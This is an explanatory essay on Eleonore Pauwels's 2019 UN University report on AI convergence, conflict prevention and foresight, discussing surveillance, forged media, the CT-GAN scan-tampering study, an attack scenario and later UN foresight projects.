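# The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks: Eleonore Pauwels's 2019 UN University report on AI and the prevention of conflict

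## Where the report came from

*The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*, subtitled *The UN and Prevention in the Era of AI*, is a report on artificial intelligence and international security. Eleonore Pauwels wrote it while she was a research fellow at the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) in New York, and the centre published it in 2019. Pauwels argues that combining AI with other powerful technologies creates new threats and opportunities, that governments understand these combinations poorly, and that the UN has few tools for foreseeing the dangers.

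Pauwels calls such combinations AI convergence, meaning that AI is joined to other technologies so that each extends what the others can do. A small example is a laboratory where software picks the next experiment and robots run it overnight. She lists biotechnology, cyber tools, robotics, 3D printing and affective computing as the partner technologies. Affective computing is software that tries to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices, bodies or behaviour, such as a program that scores how nervous a traveller looks at a border gate. All of these technologies are dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial civilian purposes and harmful or military ones. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), a later study from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of a system that helps defenders find weaknesses in software but may also help attackers exploit them faster.

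The report contains an analysis of trends, a set of scenarios, principles for responsible use of the technologies, and a proposal for a foresight team inside the UN that would convene a wider network, the Global Foresight Observatory. The UN's library catalogue lists it at 76 illustrated pages, ISBN 9789280865042, with subject headings that include military technology, data protection and propaganda. United Nations University's web page dates the report 3 January 2019, but the catalogue's date of 29 April 2019 is better, and is consistent with Think UN's *The UN and Prevention in Era of AI* (2019), a blog post from that May that quotes the report at length.

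### A think tank inside the UN

The UN General Assembly adopted the charter of the United Nations University (UNU) in 1973. According to UN Today's *UNU at 50*, the charter directs the university to research "the pressing global problems of human survival, development and welfare" and leaves it autonomous within the UN. UNU-CPR, its policy centre, took its present form in July 2018, when the university combined its New York office with policy experts from Tokyo. The centre works closely with the Secretary-General's office, and its staff have briefed the Security Council, but it serves no single UN department and the charter guarantees its academic independence.

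Pauwels had readers close to the top of the UN, but her recommendations were not binding. A UNU-CPR report presents its author's judgement, and member states do not negotiate or vote on the text.

António Guterres began his term as Secretary-General by championing prevention, the aim named in the report's subtitle. In UN usage, the word means working to stop conflicts, atrocities and crises before they start, for example by sending a mediator to rival parties before a disputed election turns violent instead of sending peacekeepers afterwards. Guterres made prevention the theme of his first formal appearance in the Security Council, on 10 January 2017, in *Remarks to the Security Council Open Debate*. He called it "not merely a priority, but the priority" (United Nations video record). He complained that far more time and money went into responding to crises than into preventing them. According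 to a United Nations news report (2017), he suggested that this might be because successful prevention doesn't attract attention.

Guterres also defined prevention very broadly. He told reporters the same day that it was more than diplomacy, according to a United Nations transcript (2017), and that it included development that reduces inequality, respect for human rights, and conditions in which people can live together without the tensions that set off conflicts. Pauwels's choice of subject makes sense under this definition. Emotion-reading software and the security of genetic data would be another agency's responsibility if prevention meant only mediation and early warning, but a broader definition brings any technology that worsens inequality or social cohesion within the UN's central task. The drawback is that it excludes very few technologies.

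In a January 2018 speech, Guterres named frontier technologies a core priority, and in July he appointed a High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation, according to an account published that autumn by the International Peace Institute's Global Observatory. In September he issued the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies*. A senior aide, Fabrizio Hochschild, presented it to member states the next month as the UN system's first internal strategy of its kind, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's report *UN Member States Call for Technology Governance*.

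The Strategy is mostly about the UN's own competence. In it, Guterres committed to training staff, reaching out to industry and civil society, supporting talks on norms, and helping governments build capacity. He linked this to his older theme, warning that without a smarter use of technology the UN would "miss opportunities to prevent conflict and sustain peace". He also promised to consult on how the UN could serve as a forum for emerging technologies that might threaten peace and security but that no existing treaty or process covers. This promise comes especially close to what Pauwels would write about.

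On the last page of the Strategy, Guterres wrote that his office would work with UNU to set up a "digital participatory platform". Cockayne and Pauwels (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, announced such a platform on 14 October, with Pauwels as its leader, and described it as a response to a mandate in the Strategy. "Mandate" slightly overstates the connection, because Guterres had asked for a way to gather feedback on how the UN could engage better with new technologies and the people who make them. UNU-CPR built something considerably more ambitious, a venue for essays and debate on who should govern AI and how. According to United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Governance*, one of the platform's three themes was mapping AI futures through scenarios, a method the 2019 report used at length.

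### From connected laboratories to AI convergence

Pauwels came to the subject through biology. Before UNU she spent ten years at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, and led its Anticipatory Intelligence Lab. *The Intelligent and Connected Bio-Labs of the Future* (Dunlap and Pauwels, 2017) surveyed how laboratories were changing. Gene editing had become quick and cheap, and companies could make DNA to order. Researchers had used pocket-sized sequencers to track Ebola and Zika outbreaks as they happened. In "cloud laboratories", robots ran experiments that researchers ordered over the internet.

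Dunlap and Pauwels cared most about the combined effect of these tools. Much of biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire at the bench and cannot get from written instructions. Each machine that takes over a manual step reduces how much of this skill an experimenter needs. More people can then do advanced work, including small teams developing vaccines and people who want to cause harm. The existing safeguards were a treaty in force since 1975, export controls, and voluntary screening of orders by DNA suppliers. Dunlap and Pauwels thought all of them had fallen behind. They also criticised two official US assessments from 2016 for recognising the danger of gene editing but overlooking how its convergence with other technologies raised the risk and shortened the time available. The thesis of the 2019 report is a broader version of that criticism. The brief also used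 short scenarios to make its case, and its summary ended with the hope that AI and sequencing might turn out to be the best defence as well.

A laboratory that takes instructions over the internet can also be attacked that way. Protecting biological data, laboratories and production from digital theft, tampering and sabotage is called cyber-biosecurity. A hospital practises it when it guards its patients' genome files against intruders. Pauwels's slides *Cyber-AI-Bio Convergence* (2021) list some weak points: genetic data in cloud storage, online patient portals, and research data that an intruder could steal or alter.

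By mid-2018 Pauwels had extended her argument beyond the laboratory. In June, on the sidelines of a symposium at the International Peace Institute, she gave a joint interview with David Li, the founder of the Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab, which the Global Observatory published as *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of the UN*. She said AI by itself was "just a form of enhanced computation" and became interesting through its convergence with other fields. In her examples, AI might recognise new epidemics from biological markers, but that would require linking laboratories, with obvious risks. It could search databases of biometric data such as fingerprints and faces, which are hard to secure against identity thieves. It could also automate a hacking campaign or detect the pattern of one.

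Li was impatient with talk of danger. He said people describe AI as if it were a nuclear bomb to be contained and supervised, when it is a tool whose effects depend on who needs it and for what. Pauwels did not really disagree, and spoke warmly of local communities building their own applications. But Li's point is a problem for anyone who hopes to borrow from arms control, which works best on things inspectors can count, unlike software on millions of computers.

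Pauwels wrote about governance again that November, in an unpublished briefing paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on what she called "bio-intelligence". In December she presented her concerns to UN readers in an essay for the *UN Chronicle*.

### SIPRI's *Bio Plus X*

The SIPRI paper was one of three that informed *Bio Plus X*, a longer study by Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin published in March 2019, a month before Pauwels's report. *Bio Plus X* covers a narrower field. It examines how combining biotechnology with AI, robotics and 3D printing affects the control of biological weapons.

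Brockmann and colleagues begin by acknowledging that "convergence" has no agreed definition. They treat it as a matter of degree, in which technologies move closer together and may or may not merge. One of their examples is bioprinting, where a 3D printer lays down living cells. They put biology at the centre and ask what each of the other technologies adds to it. Pauwels focuses on AI instead, so her report can include surveillance and deception, which have little place in a study of biological weapons.

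Brockmann and colleagues conclude that all three technologies could make some steps in developing, producing or delivering a biological weapon easier, because machines can take over manual and analytical work that people once had to do. The technologies might also permit more selective attacks, and they expose digitised biological data to theft and manipulation. Governments will struggle to control any of them, since private companies do most of the development and much of the know-how is shared as computer files.

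They also caution against exaggerating the danger. Automation covers only part of the work, and the rest demands expertise that most actors lack. They rate the danger from 3D printing as moderate, partly because people can already buy much of the relevant equipment. The same technologies can also help health authorities detect an outbreak sooner.

This is a less alarming assessment than the one in the 2017 brief, which Brockmann and colleagues cite several times. Dunlap and Pauwels had thought the technologies for largely hands-free misuse "already nearly in place". Both teams expected the barrier posed by tacit knowledge to fall, but they disagreed about how much of that knowledge the machines really absorb, and so about how much of the barrier remained. Neither team ran an experiment, so a reader in 2019 had to choose between two expert judgements. SIPRI's seems better supported, because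 Brockmann and colleagues go through the technologies one at a time and consider for each whether a simpler route to the same end already exists.

Brockmann and colleagues are much less reassuring about arms control. The main treaty, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, bans weapons by their purpose, so it still applies when the technique is new, but its institutions are weak. A support unit of three people served the whole convention, and unpaid contributions from member states had cut short a meeting in 2018. The convention had no scientific advisory board, whereas the body that implements the chemical weapons treaty has one with 25 experts. The convention's members had discussed drones and cloud laboratories without producing concrete guidance, a point for which the SIPRI team relied on Pauwels's briefing paper. Export controls are also a problem because customs officers can stop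 a machine at a border more easily than an emailed design file.

Brockmann and colleagues see a general problem behind these failings, which is that treaties and control regimes interact far less than the technologies they cover. They judge the existing frameworks "ill-equipped" to deal with the risks comprehensively. Their recommendations include creating a scientific advisory board for the Biological Weapons Convention and putting convergence on the convention's agenda. Pauwels shared the diagnosis, but she proposed a capacity for foresight across the whole UN, while SIPRI mostly proposed repairs to existing bodies.

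### Poisoned data, foresight and scenarios

Pauwels uses the term "data poisoning" more broadly than is usual in machine learning, which makes it easy to misread. In machine learning, it means corrupting the data from which a model learns. If someone slips thousands of wrongly labelled scans into the training set of a cancer-detection program, the program will learn to miss tumours, and will miss them in every hospital that installs it. Pauwels uses the phrase for altering any data to deceive the people or machines that rely on it. An intruder who edits one patient's scan in a hospital archive has poisoned data in her sense, even though no model has learned anything false and the victim may be a doctor reading the image by eye. An essay from the COVID-19 period in the European Business Review describes this broader problem, with AI automating the manipulation of medical datasets until doctors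 and researchers can no longer trust their data about a virus. Developers have to check training data to guard against the narrow kind of poisoning, while guarding against the broad kind requires everyone who keeps records to be able to show that nobody has changed them.

A scenario is a plausible account of how events could unfold that planners use to test their plans, though people often take the word to mean a prediction. Foresight, as Pauwels wants the UN to practise it, is the structured study of several possible futures to prepare decisions, without predicting which one will come. A health ministry uses two scenarios when it works through a mild epidemic, and then one in which half the case reports turn out to be false, before it decides what to buy.

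A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, such as "There is a one-in-five chance that a forged video will disrupt next year's election." Over enough elections, anyone can check how accurate the forecaster is. A scenario describes a possible event so that planners can work out how they would respond. They might suppose that a forged video of a candidate appears two nights before the vote, then ask who would examine it and who would tell the public. If they find that no official has that job, the exercise has been useful even if the video never appears. Scenarios can still be bad if they are implausible, or so vivid that planners prepare for the story and neglect duller, likelier troubles. The attack that Pauwels imagines in her report is a scenario, so it is not wrong merely because nobody has carried it out, and a later event that resembles it would not show that she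 had predicted it.

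## The report's analysis and its scenarios

This account follows two short essays in which Pauwels also set out the report's argument. The United Nations (2018) published the first in its magazine, the *UN Chronicle*, in December of that year. The World Economic Forum published the second, *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli*, in May 2019, soon after the report came out.

Pauwels saw a good deal of promise in the technologies. Her report includes scenarios about opportunities as well as risks, and she begins the United Nations essay with real cases. Software was diagnosing eye disease in parts of rural India that had too few ophthalmologists. Drones were carrying vaccines to rural hospitals in Africa. The World Bank was building a system to detect when a food crisis was about to become a famine, so that money could arrive sooner. She worries that the same abilities serve other ends. A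 government could search its data for rebellious districts in much the same way as it finds hungry ones.

### Surveillance that joins separate records

Pauwels is more concerned about linking face recognition to DNA databases than about either one separately, though each is intrusive by itself. If a station camera identifies a passer-by and the same file holds that person's genome, the file also points to relatives, including some who never gave a sample. Financial records show the person's habits, and affective computing provides a guess about their mood. An official or a company can then rank people, or try to predict what they will do, and act on the result.

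Her examples include a talking doll, My Friend Cayla, which sent recordings of children's voices and data about their emotions to remote servers. Germany banned it. In China, 5,000 school students gave photographs and saliva, without informed consent, for a database of faces and genomes. One company there was developing software to predict from people's movements and behaviour whether they would commit a crime. In an interview with UN News, *Artificial Intelligence raises ethical, policy challenges*, Pauwels called the growing network of devices that monitor people's bodies and behaviour the "Internet of Bodies". She added that the technology companies that profit from such data are often also responsible for protecting it, which creates a conflict of interest.

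Some of the report's evidence is thin. Pauwels writes that American courtrooms already use emotional analysis to detect remorse in videos of depositions, but she cites a customer success story on the website of Affectiva, which sells emotion-reading software. The story is good evidence that someone bought the software, but not that it can distinguish remorse from nerves.

The danger she describes exists whether or not the software is accurate, because any score, right or wrong, can keep an applicant from getting a job. But accuracy does affect the remedy. A regulator can keep emotion-reading software off the market until there is proof that it works, but if it does work, the regulator has to decide whether anyone should be allowed to collect the data at all.

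Pauwels connects all this to the UN through human rights. She expects the UN to find abuses harder to monitor as private companies come to hold nearly all the data and most of the expertise needed to understand the algorithms.

### Forgery, trust and violence

In the UN essay, Pauwels imagines a video, released on the eve of an election, that falsely shows an official laundering money. Other videos falsely warn of epidemics or cyberattacks. AI software that analyses behaviour and sentiment can also direct propaganda at the people most likely to respond. Once people know such videos exist, they have a reason to doubt genuine ones. Pauwels thinks this loss of trust, between citizens and their governments and among governments, could do lasting damage to the UN's work on peace and security.

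By May 2019 Pauwels was writing that states and other groups could already make high-quality forgeries that incite violence against an ethnic or religious group. Her two examples, Myanmar and India, support a somewhat different claim.

Investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council examined atrocities against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Euronews (2018) reported that they called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. They also found the company's response slow and ineffective. In Quartz, two researchers described racist cartoons, falsified images and staged news reports. AI may have influenced which posts people saw, but making this material did not require AI. *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, adds that the investigators considered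 the hate speech in the context of decades of discrimination and abuse.

Pauwels wrote that manipulative messages in India in the summer of 2018 accused certain groups of abducting children and led to more than 30 deaths. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* reports 31 people killed in 23 incidents over two years, though most of the attacks took place between April and July 2018. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports 36 deaths in about 70 attacks since the start of 2017. It argues against blaming WhatsApp and points to 29 further deaths in attacks linked to cow protection, part of a rise in vigilante violence since 2014.

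The best-known Indian clip seemed to show a man on a motorbike snatching a child. It came from a safety film by a child welfare group in Pakistan, but someone had cut the ending, in which the man brings the child back and holds up a sign warning parents how quickly a child can disappear. The BBC estimates that mobs killed ten people after the clip spread.

The examples show that false stories can help get people killed when they spread quickly among people who are already afraid, but not that AI makes this worse. AI might do so by making forgeries easier to produce and to tailor to each audience. But if trimming a few seconds from a video was enough to help incite violence, a lack of convincing forgeries was probably not what had limited the violence before.

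### Cyber-colonization

Pauwels also foresees a "cyber race", in which powerful states and large technology companies compete for data about whole populations because it feeds the AI systems that bring economic, medical and military advantage. The race may lead to what she calls cyber-colonization, in which powerful states use AI and biotechnology to understand, and potentially control, other countries' populations and ecosystems. The passage had already appeared, almost word for word, in the World Economic Forum's *The new geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (October 2018).

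Suppose a foreign company stores a country's hospital records and sequences its patients' genomes. The company learns which diseases are common there, uses the data to develop tests and drugs, and sells them to the country. The company's home government might also learn about the population's weaknesses. The country can't easily repeat the work because it lacks usable data and enough specialists. Poorer states are the most exposed to such arrangements.

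The step from understanding a population to controlling it is doubtful. A foreign power that knows a population's genomes and spending habits still needs a way to use that knowledge, such as an advertising network, a lender, or a ministry that can't function without the supplier's software. Pauwels doesn't specify these means in either essay, and without them "colonization" is mostly a metaphor for unequal trade.

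Other writers use similar words for different things. Crosston (2020), in *Cyber Colonization*, is concerned with China's marketing of advanced AI to countries in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, whereas Pauwels is mainly worried about data flowing out of weaker countries. *The Costs of Connection*, a book on data and capitalism, uses a broader idea that doesn't require a foreign state. *Preface for The Costs of Connection* defines "colonization by data" as the attempt to turn all of human life into inputs for profit, and gives the example of a person who relies on an app to remember to drink water.

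The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* objects to the loose use of "empire" in this literature. A classic empire rules diverse populations through a formal hierarchy, and most historians think the form is extinct. The essay suggests focusing more on the "comprador", a local intermediary who does business for foreign interests. This usefully corrects Pauwels's account, which treats weaker states as passive, even though a local minister probably signed the contract in her hospital example.

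### The tampered scans

Pauwels begins the May 2019 essay with an experiment on hospital scans. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that automatically adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it. It uses a generative adversarial network, which is two neural networks trained against each other, one to make fake images and the other to tell them from real ones. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, fills in new tissue to match the surroundings, and puts the cube back.

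The team hired three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and gave them 100 scans, 70 of them fake. In the first trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study. Of these, 30 had cancer added, 30 had it removed, and 20 were authentic. In the second trial, the team told them about the attack and asked them to look for tampering in 20 more scans. Five were healthy, five were cancerous, five had cancer added, and five had it removed.

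| Radiologists misled by | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Added cancer | 99% | 60% |
| Removed cancer | 94% | 87% |

Mirsky and colleagues also give higher averages: 99.2% and 95.8% before the warning, and 70% and 90% after it. The two sets of averages agree if the higher one counts a cancer-screening program, which was fooled every time, as a fourth reader. The radiologists did very well on the authentic scans in the first trial, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The warning helped much more with added tumours than with missing ones, perhaps because an added tumour gives the reader something to inspect. The warning also led the radiologists to call some genuine scans fake.

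The team also tried a cruder forgery, automatically pasting ready-made tumours into ten scans. The one radiologist who checked them caught all ten, but also rejected three real ones. The quality of the forgery mattered here, unlike in India, because experts were examining the scans closely.

The numbers are small, especially in the second trial, where one scan changes a radiologist's score in a category by 20 percentage points. Pauwels calls the victims "the most skilled doctors", which is too strong for three radiologists with at most seven years' experience. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) summarises a later test with 17 radiologists, in which 41% recognised wholly synthetic X-rays unprompted and average accuracy reached 75% after a warning. Pauwels also writes that healthy people could receive chemotherapy for tumours that don't exist. The three radiologists thought a third of the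 added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. A biopsy would normally expose the error before chemotherapy began, though the patient would still have had a needless procedure and a bad fright.

Mirsky and colleagues also showed that an intruder could reach the scans. In a covert security test at a working hospital, they intercepted and altered images on the unencrypted internal network. The software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting such traffic was not common practice. The best defence they propose is for the scanner to sign each image digitally, so that any later change can be detected. The standard file format already allowed signatures, but the team had never seen a hospital system use them.

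The hospital case illustrates what Pauwels calls "atomized responsibility", the idea that moral responsibility for the use of AI in security no longer belongs only to states and is increasingly spread among developers, users and hackers. If a forged scan harmed a patient, the intruder would be most to blame. But the supplier left the traffic unencrypted, the hospital accepted this, and the researchers published their source code so that others could study the attack. Courts often divide blame among several parties, but this is harder for the UN, because its members are states and an attack like this might not involve any state.

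### An attack in four steps

Pauwels extends the idea from hospitals to the biotechnology industry. In her scenario, attackers first tamper with the instructions that run automated production and contaminate stocks of medicines and vaccines. Next, they misuse a remotely run laboratory to make a harmful biological agent, and release it. Finally, they flood social media with warnings about contaminated medicines. Pauwels expects economic damage and possibly deaths, but she thinks the worst effect would be on people's trust in institutions, from hospitals and laboratories to food suppliers and governments.

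Pauwels calls the warnings "false narratives", though they would be partly true after the first step, which makes the scenario more realistic. A health ministry can deny a baseless rumour, but here it would have to admit that some stocks were bad and persuade people that the rest were safe, possibly before it knew which were which.

The experiment with the scans supports the first step only indirectly. It shows that altered data can deceive experts who have no reason to doubt it. But the radiologists had only the image, whereas a drug manufacturer also tests samples of its finished product. To cause the harm Pauwels describes, the contamination would have to go undetected in those tests too.

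Pauwels calls this "a likely scenario", which makes it a forecast, but a chain of four steps is less probable than its least probable step. Nobody has measured the chances, so the probabilities in the table are made up to show how the arithmetic works. Each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
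| Sabotage of production | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Misuse of a laboratory | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Release | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| False warnings online | 0.9 | 0.0135 |

The whole chain has a probability of 0.0135, or about 1 in 74. A chain of four equally probable steps would need a probability of about 0.84 at each step to be more likely than not.

Without the two middle steps, the chance of sabotage plus warnings is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, about 33 times that of the full chain, if the warnings are just as likely to follow the sabotage directly. That assumption may be too generous, since people might spread fewer rumours if nobody had released anything. But even if the chance of the last step fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the short version would have a probability of 0.25, still more than 18 times that of the full chain. A planner with these numbers should start with the short version, unless the full attack would do enough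 extra damage to outweigh its lower probability.

### Guesswork and gaps

A sceptic can say that the numbers in the table are guesses, and that this is the problem with the whole method. Tripling the two middle probabilities raises the result to about 0.12, and cutting them to a third lowers it to 0.0015. The first result is 81 times the second, and neither essay contains evidence for choosing between them. The writer of a scenario also decides which steps to include, and each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable.

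More elaborate numbers don't necessarily help. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, from researchers at Stanford University, combines five narratives with 19 indicators of growth or decline and projects them to 2075. Researchers have to state their assumptions to build a model like this, which is useful, but they still have to guess how one disaster leads to another. A more cautious approach is to study a few technologies at a time. A study for the UK government looks at combinations such as quantum computing with satellites, or AI with "digital twins", which are software models of real objects. Researchers can test a single connection of this kind, much as Mirsky and colleagues tested whether altered scans would deceive radiologists.

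Scenarios can be defended on the grounds that they serve a different purpose. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the aim in *International Security 2045 Methodology Behind Future Scenarios* (2024) as exploring possible threats and ways to avoid the least desirable futures. The United Nations used scenarios in its *Global Risk Report* to look for vulnerabilities and assess whether international institutions were prepared for them.

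Pauwels says that most of the fields in her scenario are "governed in silos", with too little understanding of how technologies might combine to create risks across all of them. In many countries a medicines regulator checks drug production, a cybersecurity agency deals with malware, and other bodies oversee laboratories or answer rumours. Even if each does its own job well, the cybersecurity agency might not think to tell the regulator about an intrusion at a drug factory, and the officials who have to speak to the public might not be warned. Planners can use the scenario to check for these gaps without knowing how likely the attack is.

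Specialists were finding similar gaps at the time. George (2019), in *The National Security Implications of Cyberbiosecurity*, wrote that the public and private bodies that ought to be responsible for cyber-biosecurity lacked organisation and money. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* adds that techniques for assessing older risks may not suit systems that depend heavily on one another. *Converging and emerging threats to health security* argues that health authorities can no longer manage such threats within the "silo of health". These papers support Pauwels's diagnosis of how governments organise themselves, but they don't make the attack in her scenario any more likely.

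The defence justifies the scenario as a planning exercise, but not the word "likely" or her statement in the same essay that "Data attacks are the nuclear weapon of the 21st century." It also doesn't settle how long the chain of events should be. Sabotage and online warnings are enough to test whether drug regulators, cybersecurity agencies and health ministries can work together, and a failure to do so would matter in many more ordinary emergencies, such as an accidental contamination. The two middle steps add the people who oversee laboratories and biological weapons, which is a good reason to include those steps in some exercises, provided that nobody treats the story's length as evidence of the danger.

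## What the report asked of the UN, and what the UN built

Think UN describes three implications that Pauwels drew from her analysis. The first is that governments and companies need "inclusive foresight" to cope with threats that combine several technologies. The second is that states in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, will be the first targets. The third is that technological change can damage people's wellbeing and their trust in each other, even if nobody uses the technology as a weapon.

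Pauwels uses "inclusive" to mean that foresight should cover the problems of many different countries. In her United Nations (2018) essay, she wanted the UN to act as a bridge between "tech-leaders" and "tech-takers". Without that bridge, planners in rich countries might spend months planning for forged election videos and never ask what a health ministry should do if its only software supplier pulls out.

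### The Global South

Pauwels argues that states without the money or specialists to secure new technologies could become "vulnerable links" or "ungoverned cyberspaces". Outsiders could take their data and the profits from it, which is part of what she calls cyber-colonization. She also expects these states' weakness to endanger their neighbours and intensify rivalry between powerful countries.

Later work supports parts of this. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) argues that high entry costs and the concentration of computing power leave poorer countries open to "predatory or extractive" data projects. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls over advanced AI, argues that surveillance tools exported to Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America create new strategic weaknesses there. It argues that safety rules made in rich countries add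 to the problem, because rules based on how much computing power a developer uses can shut out local developers, who then have to rent software from abroad.

Pauwels's argument is stronger as a claim about damage than as a claim about which countries will be attacked first. A country with few specialists will probably take longer to notice an attack and recover from it. But poorer countries won't necessarily be the first targets, because a hospital full of networked scanners gives an intruder more to tamper with than a clinic that keeps paper records.

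Pauwels proposes digital cooperation, in which states that favour responsible AI convergence would form partnerships with countries in the Global South and exchange data, talent, technology and security practices on terms that benefit both. But it is hard to decide who counts as benefiting. In 2018 Zimbabwe's government signed contracts, under a Chinese development programme, for cameras with face recognition in stations, airports and health facilities. A Chinese company was using its software to build a database of Zimbabweans' faces. Both parties could have called this a mutually beneficial exchange of data and technology. A cooperation scheme therefore needs to give some say to the people whose data is exchanged, as well as to the government that signs.

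The Global South should also share expertise, not just receive it. *Futures Thinking and Strategic Foresight in Action* (2025), from the UN Futures Lab and the International Science Council, points out that the Global South has its own foresight traditions and proven methods, which global discussions have too often sidelined.

### Wellbeing and principles

The argument about wellbeing is the hardest to test. Pauwels expects insecure work to make many people fear that they are becoming useless, and groups with no part in innovation to lose trust in their societies. She wants governments to write a "new social contract" and invest in the social networks that help communities withstand shocks. But people lose trust for many reasons, and it would be hard to tell how much of the loss technology caused. A town that loses its main employer needs much the same help whether or not AI was responsible.

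The report offers principles to guide governments, UN agencies and their partners in using the technologies responsibly. Above all, Pauwels wants to use the UN Charter to shape technology "according to a diversity of values and life experiences". She later criticised the obvious alternative, the ethics codes that many companies published in 2018 and 2019. She argued that most came from organisations led from the global North, relied on companies to regulate themselves, and rarely addressed how technologies combine. She set out her most specific tests for responsible use in 2020, when she wrote about the UN's own conduct.

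### The Global Foresight Observatory

The report's main proposal is a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence. Pauwels describes it as a "constellation" of public and private bodies, which a strategic foresight team inside the UN would convene. All of them would use the same foresight method. The Observatory would have three functions:

- write scenarios that fit particular problems and can lead to new strategies;
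- identify and involve the people who matter for each combination of technologies;
- develop coherent and responsible ways to use technology for prevention.

If a UN agency were considering emotion-reading cameras for the gates of a refugee camp, the foresight team might invite the manufacturer, the host government, a refugee organisation and a security specialist. They would work through a scenario in which an armed group steals the recordings, then either agree on conditions for using the cameras or decide against them. A different technology would require different people. This is the best argument for a network, since a standing committee of ambassadors would have the wrong members for most of these meetings.

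In the 2018 essay, Pauwels had proposed three jobs for the UN: foresight, negotiating norms, and setting standards for monitoring and oversight. The Observatory is mostly about foresight. Such a body couldn't bind governments, so they would find it easy to accept, but they could also easily ignore it.

### When prevention becomes surveillance

The UN could itself buy the kind of surveillance that Pauwels feared. After she moved to the Global Center on Cooperative Security as a senior fellow, she wrote a brief for it on the use of these technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention* (Pauwels, 2020) warns that conflict prevention may come to rely on behavioural surveillance from private firms with weakly regulated supply chains.

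Preventing conflict has traditionally depended on staff who know the local politics and on informants who trust them. UN missions now also collect social media posts, satellite images and drone video, and some parts of the UN system receive more than they can analyse. Software can help analyse this material. One common method learns how a crowd normally behaves and flags departures from the pattern, such as people running or moving against the traffic. Without other information, it can't distinguish an attack from harmless movement.

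The UN already had some commercial partnerships. Global Pulse, its initiative for real-time data, had worked with Twitter since 2016. In 2019 the World Food Programme began a five-year partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company, to improve food deliveries. Palantir had earlier run a crime-prediction system in New Orleans without the city council's consent. Pauwels is concerned that companies carry tools and methods from policing and military intelligence into humanitarian work, where a mistake has different consequences. She doesn't claim that the food programme was predicting crime.

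Pauwels wants agencies to measure false alarms, which can outnumber correct warnings even when a system detects most of the violence. Suppose 20 districts out of 1,000 are about to become violent, and a system detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the peaceful districts. It will issue 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so fewer than one warning in six will be correct. The list might still be useful if staff check each case, but Pauwels worries that they won't, because people tend to stop questioning automated advice.

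She had also become more sceptical about affective computing. In 2018 she described it as algorithms that "can successfully analyse us", but by 2020 she was writing that emotion recognition "lacks scientific validity".

Collecting the data creates another danger. In Syria, aid agencies told the UN where hospitals and other civilian sites were, and the UN passed a list of the locations to the warring parties so that they would spare them. In 2019, six attacks in the northwest hit sites or aid movements on the list. Sharing the locations failed to protect them, though this doesn't prove that the attackers used the list to choose targets. Medical workers in Greece feared that the Syrian military might steal their database, so they treated Syrian refugees without recording any personal data.

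Pauwels's recommendations fall into four groups. The UN should share guidance and build a common understanding of the risks with companies and civil society. It should develop a "theory of harm", a method for weighing a technology's benefits against its harm to civilians and human rights. It should assess a system's effects on human rights throughout the system's life, with independent evaluation and outside advice. And it should give people who suffer harm a way to complain and obtain a remedy.

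The theory of harm includes practical rules. Agencies should use data only for the purpose for which they collected it, so a food distribution register couldn't be used to find militants. Projects should have to pass checkpoints where reviewers consider possible misuse. Contracts and technical controls should stop sensitive tools from spreading to unvetted organisations.

The advice to weigh benefits against harms could justify using a risky system that might save many lives. But Pauwels also says that agencies should deploy dual-use technologies only when they can demonstrate compliance with human rights, which would rule out the system if its effects were unclear. The stricter rule seems right for the UN, because people in a war zone can seldom refuse to have their data collected, though following it would mean giving up any warnings the system could have provided.

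Pauwels's former institute continued to work on the subject. United Nations University's *Governance of AI* lists a January 2024 report on predictive technologies in conflict prevention, which offers strategies for adopting these technologies while reducing the problems.

### What the UN built

Much of the UN's later foresight work has a documented origin other than Pauwels's report. *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's 2021 reform plan, proposed a global risk report and a Futures Lab. The Millennium Project's *UN Foresight Elements report* (2022) suggested that the lab could host "public and private foresight collaboration". This closely resembles Pauwels's Observatory, but the resemblance isn't evidence that she influenced it.

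Global Pulse came closest to her idea of scenario writing. UN Global Pulse's *The Future of Data Governance*, published in April 2023, describes four worlds in 2050. The team surveyed more than 200 experts, tested the results with over 30 futurists in Dubai, and presented them to a group from the committee that coordinates UN agencies' programmes. It chose the two uncertainties that seemed to matter most and combined them:

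| | AI beyond human control | AI within human understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Companies control data | Techno-utilitarianism | The devil's bargain |
| Individuals control data | Riding the waves | Enhanced lives |

In both worlds where companies control the data, global institutions become irrelevant or disappear. The grid's columns are less satisfactory because they combine control with understanding. A company might be able to switch off a system that none of its engineers understands, and the grid doesn't cover that case.

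The exercise consulted widely, but it covered data and AI without examining how they combine with biotechnology or robotics. It also left the third function, developing approaches to prevention, to its readers. Global Pulse gave them discussion questions and a board game in which one player acts as the head of a data company, whereas the Observatory would have invited an actual head of such a company to take part.

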